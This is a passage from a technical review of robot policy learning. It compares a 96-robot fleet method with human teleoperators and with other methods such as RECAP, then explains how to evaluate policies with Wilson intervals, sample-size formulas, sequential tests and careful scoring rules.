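The 96-robot run lasted just under seven hours, excluding a lunch break. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but the software restarted each affected robot separately, and faults took up only 1.3% of robot time. The robots also didn't wait for one another. The team estimates that the fleet would have collected a third as many rollouts if every update had waited for one from each robot.

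People were a bigger constraint. The fleet finished 24 rollouts a minute, so someone had to label a rollout and reset a scene every 2.5 seconds. If doing both takes a person 30 seconds, the work occupies 12 people full time. On average, 31 of the 96 robots stood idle, or about 75 seconds of waiting per rollout, excluding faults. At HELP's ratio, 96 robots would need 16 people, eight of them trained teleoperators. The fleet's method may therefore reduce the need for trained operators more than it reduces the total number of people.

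The final policies' average success rate was 16.7 percentage points higher than that of six human teleoperators, who each did 20 trials per task. This doesn't show that the robots outperform people in general, because the teleoperators worked by remote control, and on three tasks more than eight seconds without progress counted as a failure. Their results also varied widely. On phone packaging, the worst operator succeeded 5 times out of 20 and the two best 19 times. The best operator on each task succeeded in 95% or 100% of trials, about the same as the policies.

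The policies also beat RECAP and RL Token, which both continued to use human corrections, by 11.5 and 12.3 points respectively. But on phone packaging, RECAP had 458 new rollouts and RL Token about 40, compared with 9,834 for the new method. The comparison therefore shows what a large fleet can do, but it doesn't establish that robots learn more from their own successes than from human corrections.

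### Do people have to keep supplying actions?

Zhai and colleagues call human intervention "an absolute necessity" because pretrained policies seldom find the right movement on their own in unfamiliar situations. According to the fleet study, people can stop supplying actions after a supervised start. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, considers it untenable for people to correct a robot on every new task and expects reinforcement learning in simulation to replace this.

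HELP has no experiment without human recoveries, so it can't show that they are necessary. The fleet study contradicts the general claim that they are. Its policies improved clearly on four of the five tasks without any new human actions, and the fifth was already at 98.3%.

Different starting success rates may explain the disagreement: HELP's policies began at 20% to 55%, and the fleet's at 60% or more. A robot that learns by copying its own successes has to succeed sometimes. After training on demonstrations alone, the phone-packaging policy succeeded in 2 of 120 trials. At that rate, 9,834 rollouts would contain only about 160 successes, and the small fleets show what can happen when successes are scarce. The team didn't test whether the method works from such a low starting rate.

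The supervised start also took a lot of human effort. For phone packaging, the HG-DAgger data consist of 978 successful rollouts, and people controlled the robot for 58.4% of the frames. At two to three minutes per rollout, that is 19 to 29 hours of human control for one task, on top of the demonstrations. The study shows that people can stop supplying actions for a task, but each of the five policies can do only its own task, on one model of robot, so people would have to supply actions again for a new task.

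A team with a handful of robots should therefore keep an operator at the controls. With dozens of robots and a policy that already succeeds most of the time, it makes sense to move people from corrections to resets and labels, and to test the policy often in case it gets worse.

Vedder argues from the history of language models, which first learned by imitation and became much more reliable once developers added reinforcement learning. Vedder expects robots to follow the same path through "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", in which engineers copy a real scene into a conventional simulator, train the policy there and return it to the robot. HG-DAgger's levelling off fits Vedder's doubts about corrections. Simulation would also remove the human work that remains in the fleet study, because a computer can reset a scene and check the outcome instantly. Better pretraining could shorten the initial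 supervised phase. Vedder points out that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, can already control robots on basic tasks without special training.

The evidence from real robots is mixed. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes how the company Figure trained a walking policy in simulation and transferred it to a real robot without changes, but adds that the approach works less well for many other tasks. Manipulation depends on small details of contact. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation via mechanical compliance*, tested a policy trained in varied simulations on picking up objects from a real table, a task that leaves much more room for error than inserting a plug. When the table was 6 mm higher than expected, a robot with a rigid gripper lifted the object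 in only 36.7% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 53.3%. With a flexible gripper and no further training, it lifted the object in 63.3% of attempts and triggered a safety stop in 16.7%.

One experiment with one simulator can't rule out Vedder's forecast, and simulators are improving. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes software that turns one physical task into many simulated versions, which could reduce the work of building each scene by hand. World Labs took over the simulation firm SceniX in July, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. A fair test would train a robot on a task such as phone packaging both ways and count all the human hours, including those spent building and checking the simulation.

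## Testing whether the policy has improved

Robot evaluations often have only 10 to 60 trials, as Snyder, Badithela and colleagues note in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). That is enough to detect a large improvement, but not enough to tell whether most of the differences between methods described above are real. The conditions in which the trials are run matter as much as the number of trials.

### A test procedure

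Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, recommend practices for comparing policies on real robots. The following procedure adapts their advice to policies trained on human feedback:

1. Write down what counts as success, including any time limit, before running a policy.
2. Fix the number of trials and the starting positions, and use an image overlay or marks on the table to reproduce each position.
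3. At each position, run the old and new policies in random order, without telling the evaluator which is which.
4. Let every trial run without takeovers.
5. Use robots and objects that contributed no training data.
6. Record how long each attempt takes and which steps the robot completes.
7. Repeat a fixed set of older tasks to check for lost skills.

Success criteria need more detail than people expect. Three members of Kress-Gazit's team once watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate over the table and put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two of them called this a failure and the third called it a success. The team advises having one person write the criteria and another score the trials, because the second person will notice anything ambiguous.

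Starting positions can matter more than the policy. In the team's shirt-folding test, two policies succeeded 72% and 80% of the time. Both always succeeded from three of the starting positions and mostly failed from another, so an uneven mix of positions could have reversed the result. Conditions also change over time. One policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, but after someone reorganised the lab, it failed all eight trials from the same positions. If its true success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400.

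Lighting, wear on the robot and the evaluator's attention change over time, so last month's score is a poor baseline. Engineers should run the old policy again alongside the new one. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes a good way to do this. The evaluator runs every policy from one starting position, in random order, before moving to the next position, so these changes affect all the policies about equally.

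A policy can succeed less often than another and still complete more tasks per hour. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and takes 60 seconds per attempt completes 54 tasks an hour, while one that succeeds 80% of the time and takes 40 seconds completes 72. The faster policy is better if the robot can just try again after a failure, but worse if each failure breaks something. The throughput figures are comparable only if both include reset time or both exclude it.

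Large losses of skill on old tasks can be detected with few trials. About 14 trials before training and 14 after are usually enough to detect a fall from 96% to 56%, the loss FlowDAgger caused on one task. Detecting a fall from 96% to 86% takes about 125 each time. Engineers should look at each task separately, since an average can hide a loss. In Wang and colleagues' tests, HG-DAgger raised the average score over eight tasks from 0.76 to 0.85, but its score for brewing tea fell from 0.64 to 0.60.

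### How much 50 trials can show

A success rate from a small test is only an estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that are compatible with it. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval or an exact interval when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. The simpler textbook formula is unreliable at those rates. For 30 successes in 30 trials, it gives a range of 100% to 100%, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%.

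Tang and colleagues' insertion tests make a useful example because they ran 50 trials per task, more than most. They report success rates without intervals, so the figures below are new calculations from their counts, not results from their paper. On the Ethernet task:

| Method | Successes | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceFlow | 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| Finetuning on the corrections | 41 of 50 | 69% to 90% |

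The intervals overlap for most of their length. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. Pooled over all four tasks, PreferenceFlow succeeded in 181 of 200 trials and finetuning in 169. The combined success rate is 87.5%, which gives a z-score of

$$z = \frac{0.905 - 0.845}{\sqrt{0.875 \times 0.125 \times \left(\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{200}\right)}} \approx 1.8.$$

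The usual threshold is 1.96. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. PreferenceFlow may well be better than finetuning, but these trials don't establish it. Its lead over the frozen policy is much clearer, with a z-score of 5.3.

Engineers can estimate in advance how many trials they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each policy needs about

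$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

trials. Telling 60% from 90% takes about 29 trials per policy, but telling 82% from 90% takes about 290. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials per task to resolve differences of less than ten percentage points. For two policies on a single task, that minimum is often too low. When Snyder, Hancock and colleagues compared two public VLAs in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), one put a carrot on a plate in 68 of 100 trials and the other in 76, and none of their tests could separate them.

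### What counts as an independent trial

These formulas assume that the trials are independent, which is often untrue. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, one phone-charging policy succeeded in 43 of 60 trials on one test robot and 28 of 60 on the other. Luck may have contributed, since this was the widest gap in the study, but it can't easily explain a difference of 15 successes on its own. An interval based on all 120 trials would therefore be too narrow for predicting the success rate on a third robot.

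If a robot tries to pick up five unfamiliar mugs 20 times each, the sample size for a claim about unfamiliar mugs is five, not 100, as *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out. Even if the robot can handle all five, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of such mugs it can handle has a lower bound of 57%. Testing 20 mugs five times each would make better use of the same 100 trials.

Trials also depend on one another when nobody resets the scene, because a part dropped in one job can get in the way of the next. For such tests, *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis, or adjusting for the dependence between jobs.

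Training the same model twice on the same data can produce policies of different quality, so more trials of one policy can't show whether the training method would work as well again. Evaluating the method takes several training runs, which few teams can manage on real robots.

### Stopping a test early

Testing after 50 trials, finding no clear difference, then running 50 more and testing again makes false alarms more common. If the policies are equally good and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing twice this way raises the overall chance to about 8%. Testing after every trial raises it much more.

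Sequential tests allow repeated checks without this problem. Snyder and colleagues introduced one called STEP in the 2025 paper. The evaluator sets the maximum number of trials and the acceptable error rate in advance. In a towel-folding test where the two policies succeeded 56% and 92% of the time, STEP needed 19 trials of each instead of 50.

The team's 2026 test, N-SCORE, also accepts partial credit. It keeps a running total of evidence $X$, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, with scores $r_0$ for the old policy and $r_1$ for the new one, the total becomes

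$$X_{\text{new}} = X\,\big(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\big),$$

where $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. The evaluator declares the new policy better if $X$ reaches 20. If it isn't better, $X$ doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, $X$ grows by a factor of 1.5 when the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, and halves when the reverse happens. Eight wins without a loss bring $X$ to 25.6 and end the test. If both policies fail, success-or-failure scoring leaves $X$ unchanged, but partial credit multiplies it by about 1.17 if the new policy completed five of six steps and the old one three.

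Snyder and colleagues applied STEP and N-SCORE to the five difficult real tasks from the Toyota study. When trials were scored as success or failure, STEP detected a difference between the finetuned model and the single-task policy on two tasks. When trials were scored with partial credit, N-SCORE detected a difference on four tasks and needed 286 trials in total, compared with 376 for STEP. Both tests require independent trials.

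### How scoring rules change the result

Partial credit makes a test more sensitive, but a policy can score 83% without ever finishing the task. Another policy that finishes half its attempts and fails the rest at the first step scores 50%. The second policy would be more useful in a factory, but an engineer might prefer to continue training the first. In Kress-Gazit and colleagues' pancake test, one policy succeeded in 4 of 23 trials but flipped the pancake in all 23. Its remaining problem was picking up the pancake afterwards, which the 17% success rate alone would not have shown.

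Partial credit also gives human raters more to decide. On Wang and colleagues' long tasks, a step done with a slight flaw earns half credit. A strict rater who finds flaws in three of six steps would give 0.75, while a lenient rater who overlooks them would give 1. That difference is larger than Learning While Deploying's lead over any other method on those tasks. The raters had training and a written rubric, which should reduce such disagreement. Having two people score some of the same videos would show how much remains.

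Time limits can affect both success and speed. *Learning from Fleet Experience* allowed pauses of up to eight seconds, or 25 seconds for stool assembly. A policy that pauses for ten seconds before each grasp would fail under the shorter limit but could pass under the longer one.

Wang and colleagues include failed attempts, cut off at a time limit, in their cycle time. Suppose successful attempts take 200 seconds and failed ones run to a 300-second limit. Raising the success rate from 60% to 90% then lowers the average cycle time from 240 seconds to 210, although the robot moves no faster. To measure speed, evaluators should also report the time taken by successful attempts alone.

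### RECAP as a moving baseline

Better statistics can't fix a comparison with a weak version of a competing method. At least three papers from 2026 compare a new method with RECAP, and each team built its own version:

| | Original RECAP | *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Wang and colleagues | *ROVE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | π0.6, pretrained with advantage labels | π0 after HG-DAgger, one policy per task | π0.5 after SFT, one policy for eight tasks | A VLA for a humanoid |
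| New data | One or two rounds | One round | Two rounds, about 60 robot-hours each | The same robot data as ROVE |
| Human corrections | On most tasks, all labelled positive | Yes, all labelled positive | None in the new rollouts | Yes, labelled positive after the adaptation period |
| Value function | Large, trained on many tasks | Small, one per task | Same network design as their own method | Trained with a different loss from ROVE's |
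| Actions labelled positive | Usually about 40%, set for each task | Top 30%, set for each task | Top 30% over all tasks together | Not given |
| Result | Throughput up by half or more | 85.8% average success, from 81.0% | 0.85 average score, from 0.76 | Below ROVE on average |

Several of these changes could put RECAP at a disadvantage. In the original experiments, box assembly improved only in the second round, so a one-round test might stop too early. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, RECAP succeeded in 75.0% of phone-packaging trials, slightly below its starting policy's 79.2%.

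Wang and colleagues used one threshold for all eight tasks to avoid tuning each separately, but the original method sets a threshold for each task. A shared threshold may give some tasks too few positive labels. This could explain why their version improved tea and juice but barely changed cocktails and shoes, though they didn't test this. *ROVE* may have helped the method in one respect, because its version of RECAP doesn't automatically label the operator's first hesitant moments as good.

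RECAP's rank varies between studies. It beat AWR in Amin and colleagues' tests but did worse than AWR in Yang and colleagues' phone assembly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it tied with HG-DAgger over all eight tasks and was slightly ahead on the four long ones.

None of this shows that the teams were careless, because the original method depends on a large value function and special pretraining, which are hard to reproduce, and any team will know its own method best. But these results only rank particular versions of the methods on particular tasks. A fair comparison would give every method the same starting policy, data, number of rounds and time for tuning, preferably with help from the people who developed each one.

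### Why fewer takeovers may not mean a better policy

The takeover rate is popular because it takes no extra work to record, but it depends on the operator as well as the policy. Suppose the robot makes a serious mistake in 40% of rollouts and the operator catches 90% of those mistakes. Takeovers then occur in 36% of rollouts. If the operator gets tired or starts to trust the robot, and so catches only half of the mistakes, the rate falls to 20% even though the policy hasn't changed. This is a reason for caution, but nobody seems to have measured how large the effect is when people train VLAs.

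Operators may also deliberately hold back from taking control. For its version of RECAP, *Learning from Fleet Experience* collected new rollouts that included failures. In flower arranging, people controlled the robot for only 2.4% of the frames, yet 35 of 48 rollouts (73%) failed. In stool assembly, they controlled it for 21.0% of the frames, and 212 of 559 rollouts (38%) failed.

The trend can depend on how human intervention is measured. If takeovers become half as frequent but twice as long, the number of takeovers falls while the share of frames under human control stays the same.

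A better measure during training is the share of all rollouts that succeed without a takeover. An inattentive operator can't easily inflate it, because a mistake that nobody catches usually ends in failure. An overcautious operator can still lower it by interrupting attempts that would have succeeded. Engineers can check for this by setting aside some rollouts in which operators may intervene only for safety, and scoring them by the same written criteria as the final test.
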